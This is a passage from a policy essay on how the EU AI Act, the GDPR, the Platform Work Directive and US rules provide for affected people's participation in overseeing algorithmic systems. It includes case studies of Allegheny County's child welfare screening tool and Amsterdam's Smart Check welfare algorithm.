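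Claimants would at least learn from the notices that software had scored them. Operators must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so a city could no longer delete them after three. Six months may still be too short for a claimant whose appeal takes eight.

Article 27 comes closest to requiring participation. The city would have to describe how it uses the system, which groups the system is likely to affect and what specific harm they might suffer. It would also have to plan what to do if that harm occurs, including how people can complain. It would send the results of this assessment to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, and would have to update the assessment if those facts change.

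The Act leaves consultation with those groups to recital 96, which, as Kaminski and Malgieri point out, only suggests that operators could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. The European Parliament had proposed a duty to consult, with an exemption for smaller companies. The final Act has no such duty, so a city could assess the risks to its language minority without speaking to anyone in that minority.

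The 2026 amendments make this assessment easier to complete. The city may now refer to its data protection assessment or copy parts of it, which avoids writing the same thing twice. But this also lets a city that consulted nobody for the data protection assessment repeat that omission here. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, must also produce a questionnaire for operators. The office could reduce the risk of repeated omissions by asking who took part and what changed as a result, though the amended article doesn't require it to.

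Developers' monitoring under Article 72 can draw on data from operators or other sources, so developers may use claimants' reports but don't have to. The Commission was originally supposed to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan. The European Union replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that developers can adapt the plan to their own organisations. Adding a line to the template for reports from affected people would take little effort, though developers could leave it out of their plans.

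Serious incidents under Article 73 include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination against a language minority could qualify. Reports are due within two to fifteen days, depending on the severity and type of incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Claimants can't file these reports themselves, but evidence like the charity's comparison of 80 benefit forms could make it hard for the supplier to deny knowing about an incident.

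### Complaints and explanations

Claimants can instead use Article 85, which lets any person or organisation complain to the market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the Act. A charity can therefore complain without naming a client. But the complaint has to concern a breach of a rule that already applies, and showing that the city's model makes more mistakes with one group isn't enough to prove a breach.

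Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Suspending a benefit would clearly qualify. The city might argue that opening an investigation is only a preliminary step. If that argument succeeded, many of the 2,000 wrongly investigated claimants would be left without an explanation.

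Bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights have better access to evidence. Under the amended Article 77, they can ask the market surveillance authority for documents they need for their work, and the authority must obtain them from the developer or operator if necessary. A claimants' charity that can't get the error rates itself could ask the national equality body to request them.

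The 2026 regulation also expands the role of the AI Office, which now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The office may act on an Article 85 complaint, but its new procedure gives far more rights to the company under investigation than to the person who complained. The company can see the preliminary findings and the file, and can offer commitments that end the case. The regulation gives complainants no right to comment on those commitments. If a national authority asks the office to act, the office must say within four months whether it will, but no such deadline applies to complaints from affected people.

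### Old systems and a dispute over dates

The invented city may have much longer to comply than the table indicates. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system is already on the market or in use before the postponed duties begin, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

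That is 32 months after 2 December 2027. At its present rate, the city would wrongly investigate about 427 members of the language minority in that time. Much would depend on whether monthly retraining counts as a significant change in design. Switching to a new kind of model probably would count, but a supplier could argue that retraining the same model on new claims does not change the design.

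Lawyers and officials could also reasonably disagree about whether the monitoring and incident reporting duties already apply to some products. The original Act delayed the obligations for AI in Annex I products until August 2027. The new version of Article 113 postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the two duties are in Articles 72 and 73, which belong to another chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* concludes that they have applied to developers of products in Section A of Annex I since 2 August 2026. That would be a year earlier than under the original Act, although the new law was meant to give companies more time.

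Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, instead gives 2 December 2027 as the start of incident reporting for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. These later dates fit the rest of the text better. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed Section 1, Article 111 exempts existing systems until they change after the postponed date, and the guidance on monitoring plans isn't due until September 2027. But the legislators did not postpone Articles 72 and 73 by name, so a cautious manufacturer of medical devices would start reporting now.

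### Sensitive data for detecting bias

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, restricts the use of *special categories* of data, such as health, religion and ethnic origin. Language isn't on the list, but a record that someone speaks a minority language can reveal their ethnic origin. This has left organisations unsure whether they may collect the data they need to test a system for discrimination.

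The new Article 4a of the AI Act, which already applies, gives organisations a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias in AI systems. The old provision covered only developers of high-risk systems. The European Union extended it to operators of those systems, and to developers and operators of other AI systems, because bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system. They may process sensitive data only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must also restrict access to the data, protect it with measures such as replacing names with code numbers, and record why they needed it.

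Article 4a also forbids sharing the data with other parties or letting them access it. If the invented city relied on this article, it could hardly give a list of claimants' languages to an independent university or a trust that claimants help to run. Either body could instead ask claimants directly for their explicit consent, which is a separate basis in the GDPR.

The city would also have to delete the data once it had corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that came sooner. This protects people from a permanent register of minorities. But if a later update doubled the error rate again, the city would no longer have the data that first revealed the fault. Keeping a test set of forms from consenting claimants, as the panel did with the 30 forms, would partly solve this.

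Article 4a permits the search for bias but expressly does not require it, so claimants can't use the article to force a city to check for bias.

### Workers on digital platforms

People who deliver food or drive passengers through an app have much stronger rights on paper. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise paid work through automated systems. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how decisions made or supported by these systems affect the people who work through it, including their working conditions and equal treatment. It must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation and give them information about it.

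If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, the platform must take the steps necessary to prevent such decisions in future, including, where appropriate, changing or discontinuing the system. The representatives can't order these steps themselves. The directive also doesn't define "involvement", so a platform may try to satisfy the duty with one meeting about a finished report.

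Under other articles, a platform must tell representatives in detail which decisions such a system takes or supports, what data it uses and how much weight its main parameters have. It must do this before introducing the system or making changes that affect working conditions, and it must consult representatives on decisions likely to lead to substantial changes. They may bring an expert of their choice if they need one to form an opinion, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's expenses if they are proportionate.

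The directive also addresses some reasons people don't report harm. Platforms must let workers contact one another and their representatives privately, and must not monitor these conversations. Countries must protect people who complain from retaliation. If a worker presents facts suggesting they were dismissed for using these rights, the platform generally has to prove it had another reason.

Self-employed couriers have fewer collective rights than employees. Their representatives can receive detailed information about the systems and the results of the evaluation, and can request a review of a decision on their behalf, but only where the protection of personal data is concerned. Only employees' representatives have the right to take part in the evaluation and bring a paid expert, so a courier's employment status affects how far their representatives can shape the evaluation. The directive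 makes employment easier to establish by legally presuming it when the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work.

Data protection authorities can impose fines for breaches of the articles on automated management, including the requirement for an evaluation every two years. These fines can reach the GDPR's higher limit of 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover. Countries set their own penalties for breaches of the consultation rules.

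All of this depends on national legislation, because a directive requires governments to pass laws. The deadline for this one was 2 December 2026. If a country is late, the Commission can take it to court, but a courier there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Countries may also let unions and employers agree on different arrangements for consultation.

### Consultation under the GDPR

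Some rights for benefit claimants won't apply until 2027, but those under the GDPR have applied since 2018. An organisation that plans to use personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk must first carry out a *data protection impact assessment*. Under Article 35(9), it must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". This duty is binding, but the organisation judges when seeking views is appropriate and may take commercial interests and security into account.

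Kaminski and Malgieri call the duty significant on paper but criticise the official guidelines, which suggest that a survey could be enough. Those guidelines also advise organisations to record why they didn't ask anyone or went ahead against the views they received. A claimants' charity could ask to see that record, but the city doesn't have to publish it, and authorities don't check every assessment.

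The article concerns "intended" processing, so organisations usually consult people before launch. They must review the assessment when the risk changes, which gives affected people an argument for being consulted again. If 12 claimants reported the same fault in the form, the city would find it hard to argue that the risk had not changed. An organisation that fails to carry out a required assessment can be fined up to 10 million euros or 2% of worldwide turnover, but each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

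The Platform Work Directive classes platforms' automated management of workers as high-risk data processing. It requires platforms to seek the views of workers and their representatives in all cases, not just "where appropriate", and to give the finished impact assessment to workers' representatives. EU legislators could have written an equivalent rule for benefit claimants.

### The Council of Europe's convention

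The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It binds only the states that ratify it. They must have measures to identify and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law and, "where appropriate", these must take account of the perspectives of people whose rights may be affected. The main duties cover public authorities and companies acting for them, while states have more choice about how to deal with other companies.

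The convention is more specific about remedies. People significantly affected by a system should get enough information to contest a decision and, where relevant and appropriate, the use of the system itself. That could let the city's claimants challenge the use of fraud scoring as well as an individual wrong score. But the convention creates obligations for states, so claimants would need national law to put these provisions into effect.

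A Council of Europe committee adopted a method called HUDERIA in 2024 to help states and organisations carry out the assessments. An organisation using it first analyses the context and decides how much scrutiny the system needs. It then identifies and involves the people who may be affected, assesses how severe and likely the harms are, and plans how to prevent or repair them. It repeats these steps as the system or its setting changes. HUDERIA goes further than the AI Act by making the involvement of affected people a stage of the assessment with its own aims. But it is guidance, and states can use other methods.

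### Rules in the United States

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, covers evaluation after deployment more directly than most laws. It suggests that organisations give users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal outcomes, and include this feedback in the measures they use to evaluate the system. In the invented city, one such measure could be the number of successful appeals in each language group. The framework is voluntary, and NIST can't penalise organisations that ignore it.

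Kaminski and Malgieri found that NIST weakened the language between drafts. In an earlier version, NIST asked organisations to integrate feedback from "external stakeholders" on AI's effects. The final version refers instead to people outside the team that built or deployed the system, so a company could comply by consulting its own employees in another department, such as sales.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to introduce minimum practices for high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies must also seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate. An agency must stop using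 any high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum practices, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

The memorandum replaced one from 2024 that had put more emphasis on consulting affected communities, including underserved ones. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had encouraged agencies to work with community organisations on AI in public benefits, was also rescinded. Such rules can change quickly with a new administration. They also don't bind city governments, and people who believe an agency has ignored them generally can't sue on that basis.

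Washington and Colorado have more demanding laws on facial recognition. A state agency that intends to use the technology must publish an accountability report, accept public comments and hold at least three community meetings. The report must describe possible unequal effects on marginalised communities and how the agency will receive and answer feedback from people the system affects. The agency must consider the public's comments but may still go ahead. A city could use the same process for a fraud-detection model, and residents could easily check whether the three meetings had taken place.

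### Vague duties and missing resources

Kaminski and Malgieri explain this pattern by noting that different groups wanted participation for different reasons. Some campaigners wanted communities to control technology, or to be able to reject it. Companies and regulators preferred risk management, in which an organisation examines its own systems and decides how to reduce the dangers. Both groups could support wording about involving stakeholders. The resulting laws mostly follow the risk management approach, with phrases such as "may involve" and "to the extent possible", and treat affected people as a source of information about risks.

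Few of the laws define who the stakeholders are. Some refer to civil society organisations, others to "external parties" or affected groups. Almost none explain what it means to represent a group, so the organisation under scrutiny can choose the representatives. Colorado's facial recognition law is an exception. It borrows a definition from environmental law, under which a neighbourhood counts as disproportionately affected if, for instance, more than 40% of its households have low incomes. A definition based on neighbourhoods works for street cameras, but it would miss a language minority spread across a city.

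Affected people also lack money, information and technical help. Kaminski and Malgieri knew of no law that explicitly funds these things for them. The Platform Work Directive is at least a partial exception, since it requires larger platforms to pay for the workers' expert. Kaminski and Malgieri hoped that the AI Act's provisions on AI literacy, which mention affected people, might justify more support. The 2026 amendments make that less likely, because they replaced the duty to ensure sufficient AI literacy among staff with a duty to support its development. Neither duty covers training for the people a system scores.

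Objections may also never leave the company. Once European standards for high-risk AI are in place, a developer that follows them will be presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, similarly gave companies a defence if they followed NIST's framework. If a community tells a developer that a system should not be used at all, and the developer records the meeting and carries on, it may still have complied with every standard, and regulators may never learn of the objection.

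### A group right to contest

Kaminski and Malgieri want the law to treat affected people as rights holders whom a system may harm, and to let them exercise those rights together. Many individuals can already object to an automated decision or ask for a new one. Under their proposed *group right to contest*, enough individual challenges would force the operator to reassess the system's risks and notify the regulator. A very high number could lead the regulator to withdraw the system. A representative could instead bring a case for a whole group by showing that the system discriminates against or otherwise harms the group.

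In the invented city, the outcome would depend on where the threshold is set. If one in ten wrongly investigated people challenges the decision, the city receives 200 challenges a year, 16 of them from the language minority. That would never reach a citywide threshold of 500. A threshold of 0.3% of any group's members would require 12 challenges from the minority's 4,000 claimants, who would pass it, and 288 from the other 96,000, who would fall short with 184. But if fear or a badly translated letter halved the minority's challenges to eight, neither group would reach the threshold and nothing would happen. Kaminski and Malgieri accept that a lack of challenges doesn't prove a system is safe.

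A representative case avoids this difficulty because it depends on evidence, not on how many people complain. The charity could present its finding about question 14, and the regulator could order the city to reconsider the cases of the 120 people a year who answered yes and were wrongly investigated, whether or not they had complained. The right to bring such a case would be of little use without a right to data, because the charity would need access to enough records to prove the pattern.

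Article 80 of the GDPR already lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or go to court for them. The European Union also requires member states to let platform workers' representatives act for several people at once. But winning these cases doesn't automatically trigger a new evaluation of the whole AI system, the step Kaminski and Malgieri want to add.

They also suggest measures that need less political support. Regulators could require companies to explain why they didn't consult affected people, as an early Californian draft would have done, or to report when they launch a system despite objections. These rules wouldn't force a company to change its plans, but they would create a written record that a regulator, journalist or court could later use.

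### The case for flexible rules

Lawmakers have good reasons not to prescribe participation in detail. A small company that sells appointment software to clinics may not be able to afford a consultation for every update, while a large competitor can, so a strict rule could protect the large company from competition. The European Union justified its 2026 amendments partly by citing delayed technical standards and higher-than-expected compliance costs.

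Participation also takes up participants' time. If every council, employer and bank in a country had to consult disabled people about each AI system, disability organisations would receive far more invitations than they could answer. Kaminski and Malgieri warn that this could exhaust affected groups, and that well-funded organisations might use strong consultation rights to push their own interests ahead of more vulnerable people's. They also fear that rigid rules would discourage experiments with better methods, which matters because there is still little evidence about which methods work.

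These arguments are stronger against prescribing a method than against requiring organisations to involve affected people at all. A hospital and a delivery platform should be able to choose between interviews, audits and a panel. But if the law requires involvement only "where appropriate", an organisation can avoid the cost by deciding that it is never appropriate. The Platform Work Directive takes a workable approach by specifying who takes part and the maximum interval between evaluations, while leaving the method open.

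For public benefits, a similar rule could require an evaluation with claimants' representatives every two years and after any major change, with a paid expert and a published reply to their findings. Small suppliers could be exempt, because the duty would fall on the public body that uses the system. Cities that use the same model could share one evaluation, so that claimants' organisations wouldn't have to repeat the work, as long as each city still checked its own forms and translations.

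## What participation changed in Allegheny County and Amsterdam

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania and the city of Amsterdam both let outsiders comment on systems that score people for risk. Allegheny has used its score since 2016 to help decide which reports about children to investigate. Amsterdam tested a risk score on welfare applications in 2023, for much the same purpose as the invented city's fraud scoring, and dropped it within the year. Officials, researchers and journalists have documented what people objected to in both cases and what happened next.

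### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

When somebody phones the county about a child, state law requires an investigation if the caller alleges abuse. If the concern is neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, county staff decide whether to investigate. For these cases, the tool produces a score from 1 to 20 that reflects how likely a judge is to order the child's removal from home within two years.

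Allegheny County wanted the tool because staff were missing dangerous cases. The county had received reports about four in five local children who died or nearly died from abuse, but had not investigated (Dalton, 2017, *Using Predictive Modeling to Improve Child Welfare Decision Making in Allegheny County*). The first version of the tool based its score on more than 100 factors from 21 linked sources, including child welfare records, jail bookings and publicly funded treatment for addiction and mental illness, according to the county's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Treatment that parents pay for privately does not appear in the publicly funded treatment records.

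The authorities carry out removals, so a model that predicts removal may learn their habits as well as the danger to children. Allegheny County replies that the outcome is reasonably independent of its own staff because a judge makes the decision and the parents, child and county all have lawyers. On its current public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county describes the score as the likelihood of a child experiencing harm, so a parent who read only that page would not know that this description is open to dispute.

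The county held six meetings about the project. The first three collected feedback from "key external stakeholders and funders". The county then invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), to three open meetings. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), a county-commissioned evaluation of the launch, lists advocacy groups, service providers, court staff and "consumer groups" as the audience for such presentations. People asked about privacy and whether the tool could worsen racial or economic disparities. The presenters answered that the tool used only data the county already held and might leave less room for screeners' biases.

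After the launch, the evaluators interviewed outsiders, who liked the tool and the county's openness, though one remarked that the presentation had not changed in two years. The listed interviewees did not include any parents under investigation.

Two ethicists, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, also reviewed the tool before launch. Their report appears in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). They approved the tool on conditions including staff training, continued monitoring and adequate resources. They accepted that Black children were almost three times as likely as white children to have contact with the child welfare system, and that a model trained on such data could reinforce bias. They thought this mattered less than in predictive policing, because a high score would lead to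 an inquiry meant to help the family. The county agreed that its interventions aimed to protect rather than punish. It also decided that consent was not a concern, since call screeners could already look up all the data.

This argument depends on what an investigation is like for a family, but Dare and Gambrill mention no interviews with families. *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) reports on later workshops, held in 2018 with 83 people, including families in the child welfare system, agency employees and service providers. In its summary of the workshops, Toi Āria names general distrust of the existing system as a major reason people felt uneasy about algorithms, and suggests more transparency and better communication. Two of the tool's developers, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, were among the researchers, so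 the study was not fully independent.

In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked whether agencies should use such models at all. In seven workshops, 35 people who had been through the child welfare system or worked in it worried that the models would perpetuate its problems or make them worse. They proposed alternatives that used little technology or none. Some wanted the money to go to families instead.

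It is hard to find a change to the tool that came from affected people. The county writes that feedback from its community meetings influenced the project throughout, but gives no example with that claim. It left race out of the model, which addressed a concern raised at the meetings. But the developers had found that race did not make the score more accurate, so the county lost little by leaving it out. Other changes came from experts and staff. The county gave screeners three hours of training, withheld the scores from investigators and, in the second version, stopped predicting whether someone would report the family again.

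Evaluations of the tool in use were mixed but mostly favourable. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children reported before the launch with about 34,000 reported after it. The share investigated did not rise, and more of the investigated children turned out to need further help. Individual screeners became no more consistent, but the data could have revealed only a very large change.

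Screeners were less impressed. Of the 18 who answered a survey in early 2017, half were confident the tool could assess risk accurately. Some complained that it could not take account of a family's improving situation. Under the first version, supervisors declined to investigate more than a third of the cases the tool had marked as mandatory. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) reports something similar in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores, noticed extreme ones and seldom changed a decision to match. If screeners in Allegheny behave the same way, the tool affects decisions less than its supporters or critics suppose.

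Allegheny County still uses its screening tool. Under the current rules, the default is to investigate if a household scores 18 or more and has a child under 16, and not to investigate if it scores 12 or less and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override both defaults.

### The dispute over racial disparity

The county's main reply to its critics is that the tool has narrowed the gap between Black and white children. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises a second Stanford evaluation and compares the result with two other studies. One is by Rittenhouse and colleagues, who also used Allegheny's data, and the other is Grimon and Mills's randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado. The table shows how much of the original gap disappeared at each stage.

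| Study | Investigations | Cases opened | Removals from home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Stanford evaluation | 32% (not statistically significant) | 92% | 100% (not statistically significant) |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 46% | 91% | 73% |
| Grimon and Mills, Colorado | 50% | Not reported | Not reported |

The agreement is impressive, and the randomised trial is especially useful because it rules out many other explanations. The Allegheny studies are less able to rule these out because the county changed other policies when it introduced the tool, and the second evaluation covers the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. The evaluators therefore also tracked abuse reports, which the county must always investigate, as a comparison. The share of investigations that led to an open case fell by 20% for the reports the tool scored and by 18% for the abuse reports, so the tool probably caused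 little of the fall. The county calls all three studies independent, but Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who developed the tool, co-wrote the one by Rittenhouse.

Critics instead compare the algorithm with the screeners who used it. Cheng and colleagues, cited in the 2026 study *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children, which screeners' judgement reduced to 9%. The ACLU, one of the groups the county had invited to its open meetings, published an audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, in 2023. According to *Incident 502*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, the ACLU found that the tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents.

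These findings don't contradict the county's, because Cheng and colleagues compared screeners who had the tool with the tool acting alone, while the county's studies compare the years before and after the launch. A score can be more biased than the people who read it and still help them decide more evenly than they did before. But given the figures from Cheng and colleagues, it is risky to give the score more weight, as automatic defaults might. The county's 2024 research review lists their study in its references but doesn't discuss those figures.

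The gap can also narrow without the agency intervening less. In the first evaluation, the gap in opened cases shrank partly because the county opened more cases on white children. Someone who thinks those children needed help will call this progress, but a parent who sees the agency as a threat will think it put more families at risk.

### How official records can absorb an objection

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, by Srijan Pandey and Devansh Saxena, proposes a reason why objections like that parent's have so little effect. They call it the *legibility trap*, after the political scientist James Scott's idea that states simplify people's lives into categories they can administer. An agency has to document participation to account for it, so it counts meetings and sorts feedback under headings it chose beforehand. A worry about data security fits one of these headings and gets an answer,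 but a demand not to build the system fits none and disappears from the record. The agency can then truthfully report that it consulted the community. Keeping better records does not help if the headings stay the same.

Pandey and Saxena read 22 documents about three systems: Allegheny's tool, police facial recognition in Detroit and surveillance technology in Oakland. For each document, they noted who spoke, what words described the public's contribution, how officials justified decisions, where community voices appeared in the text and what was missing. In the eight Allegheny documents, they found families described only as people whose data the tool uses, never as participants. They found no sign that anyone had considered whether signs of poverty should count as signs of danger to a child.

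Part of Pandey and Saxena's account goes further than the documents support. They quote the county on its early meetings with "key external stakeholders" but omit its next sentence, which describes open meetings for more than 30 groups. They describe the discussion as being about who owned the data, although Hornby Zeller Associates also recorded talk of racial and economic disparity. The "consumer groups" in the audience may have included parents. The method called for one document written by the community in each case, but the Allegheny list has none. The evidence of what families thought comes from later research, such as the 2018 workshops, so officials could not have recorded those views before the 2016 launch.

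The argument is stronger when it concerns what the county chose to write down, because a study of documents can't show who attended meetings or what officials learned from conversations. Parents may have come to every meeting, but the county's account doesn't report anything they said.

The county eventually recorded the objections to the tool's purpose in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Participants in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops had said that the models extend surveillance, that the money should go to families and that families should have more say. The department wrote that the concerns "did not appear justified", partly because nobody had shown participants the evidence on racial gaps.

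That is a fair answer to the charge that the tool increases racial bias, but not to the claim that the money would do more good as direct help. That claim is a judgement about priorities, which no measurement of the tool could refute. The review treats the objections as a gap between perception and reality. Its next steps cover training, feedback to screeners, the display of scores and further evaluation, but not the involvement of families. Pandey and Saxena's theory would predict that the objections would vanish from the record. They remained, but the county recorded them as misunderstandings, which had much the same effect.

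### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the Dutch learned that their tax authorities had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the national government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could do better. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, city officials told journalists in 2023 they were building a "fair" algorithm, and the city later gave the journalists versions of the model and data from its tests. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), based on an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*.

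Smart Check predicted which new welfare applications were likely to contain serious errors and so deserved an investigation. Caseworkers were already choosing cases by hand, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save 2.4 million euros a year. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect.

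The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the plan, but the Participation Council did not. The council is an advisory body of 15 members, including people on benefits and their advocates. Officials first showed it the plan in the autumn of 2021. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate.

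The two sides were partly counting different things, because Smart Check looked for serious errors of any kind, which are more common than fraud. But the council's point about proportion still holds, since most applicants would have gone through a risk assessment despite having done nothing wrong.

In response to the council's comments, the city cut the number of variables in the model and removed some that could introduce bias, including age. The city did not stop the project, and the council withdrew from it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system.

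Amsterdam defined fairness as an equal burden of wrongful investigation across groups, the measure that also shows the invented city's language gap. Its first test, in May 2022, went badly. The team then *reweighted* the training data so that past cases of serious error counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers.

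| Test | Who was more likely to face a wrongful flag |
|---|---|
| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch applicants, with non-Western nationals at nearly twice the risk of Western ones; men, by 14% |
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| Reweighted model, on past data | Neither Dutch nor non-Dutch applicants |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch nationals and women; also applicants with children, according to Lighthouse Reports |

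Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting could balance the figures for migrants overall and still leave migrant women worse off. He also rejected the idea of judging people by what others had done.

The pilot ran from April to July 2023, according to the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the national register of algorithms. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications while caseworkers reviewed the same ones. In earlier tests it had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the pilot it picked out the right cases no better than they did, and it flagged more people than expected, although the city had built it to flag fewer. The bias also returned, this time against different groups.

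A pilot of that size can miss discrimination against a small group. If the invented city tested its model on 1,600 claims, about 64 would come from the language minority. At a 4% error rate, two or three of those people would be wrongly investigated, compared with one at everyone else's rate, and that difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Amsterdam's groups were much larger, but de Koning still concluded that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, and the team wanted another year of testing.

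In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the city council he would have found it very hard to defend an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to choosing cases without the algorithm, though the city had measured bias in their decisions too. The city has promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

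Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) summarizes the episode and credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use, but does not mention that the council had asked the city to stop. One short notice is weak evidence of how a city remembers, but it fits Pandey and Saxena's theory better than most of their Allegheny documents do.

### What made a difference

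Affected people in these cases found few technical faults that experts had missed. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam had also warned about biased historical data, and the ethicists in Allegheny discussed racial disparity before any family took part in a workshop. Journalists, not claimants, found that Smart Check was harder on applicants with children, a group the city had not checked. If affected people discovered any problem early, it was most likely the bias of Amsterdam's caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing council member, said the council had always called the existing process discriminatory, but she said this after the pilot, and the journalists don't report which groups the council had in mind.

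Affected people did challenge assumptions that the experts had accepted. When Dare and Gambrill approved the Allegheny tool, they relied on the assumption that investigations were a form of help. Families who had been investigated could have told them how often that was true, and many of those who later spoke to researchers saw the agency as punitive. In Amsterdam, van der Vliet and other advocates thought the real problems were the rising cost of living, the paperwork and the city's distrust of claimants. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.

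Neither government acted on such objections directly. Amsterdam ran its pilot a year after the Participation Council had asked it to stop, and ended it because of the bias and the weak results. If Smart Check had performed as it did in the early tests, the city would probably have kept it despite the council's objections. Allegheny County kept its tool after favorable evaluations.

Still, the objections may have made Amsterdam more likely to act on the bad figures. The city had committed to a limited trial with a comparison group and to two tests that the model could fail. An elected official had to defend the outcome in public, shortly after a scandal that had brought down a government, and knew that critics were waiting for the results. De Koning's team saw the same figures as a reason to keep refining the model. In Allegheny, most of the people who judged the results also ran the tool,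 and the families who opposed it had no body like the Participation Council to write a letter for them.

Pandey and Saxena draw a stricter conclusion from Oakland, where the city council must by law consider the privacy commission's recommendation before approving surveillance technology. They credit four conditions: a power of refusal already set in law, a reviewing body outside the police, a requirement that the city justify the technology, and yearly reports. But a lawsuit accused the police of withholding documents the commission had requested, and its nine volunteers had no full-time staff to pursue them. In St. Paul, Minnesota, according to Stapleton and colleagues, parents and teachers organised without being invited and blocked an algorithm meant to predict which children would end up in the juvenile justice system.

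Allegheny and Amsterdam differ in too many ways to show which of these features matters most. A missed case of child abuse can lead to a child's death, while a missed error on a welfare form costs money, so officials have more reason to keep the Allegheny tool whatever families say. The Allegheny tool had also been running for years when researchers met with families, while Amsterdam's never got beyond a trial. Most importantly, Amsterdam had both the more organised opposition and the worse test results. Separating the effects of the two would require a city where the system tested well and claimants still opposed it.

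## Broad participation compared with expert-only monitoring

In Allegheny County and Amsterdam, affected people found few technical faults that experts had missed. A city with a limited budget could reasonably question spending 18,000 euros a year to pay a panel of 30 claimants when the same money would buy six weeks of a good auditor's time.

### The case for experts

Suppose the invented city gives the whole job to an independent firm. Its auditors can read the model's code, rerun old versions and work out whether a gap between two groups could be due to chance. Some faults are visible only to people who can do this. For example, if the supplier accidentally trained the model on notes that investigators write after a case has ended, the model would do very well in tests and badly on new claims, and no claimant could see why.

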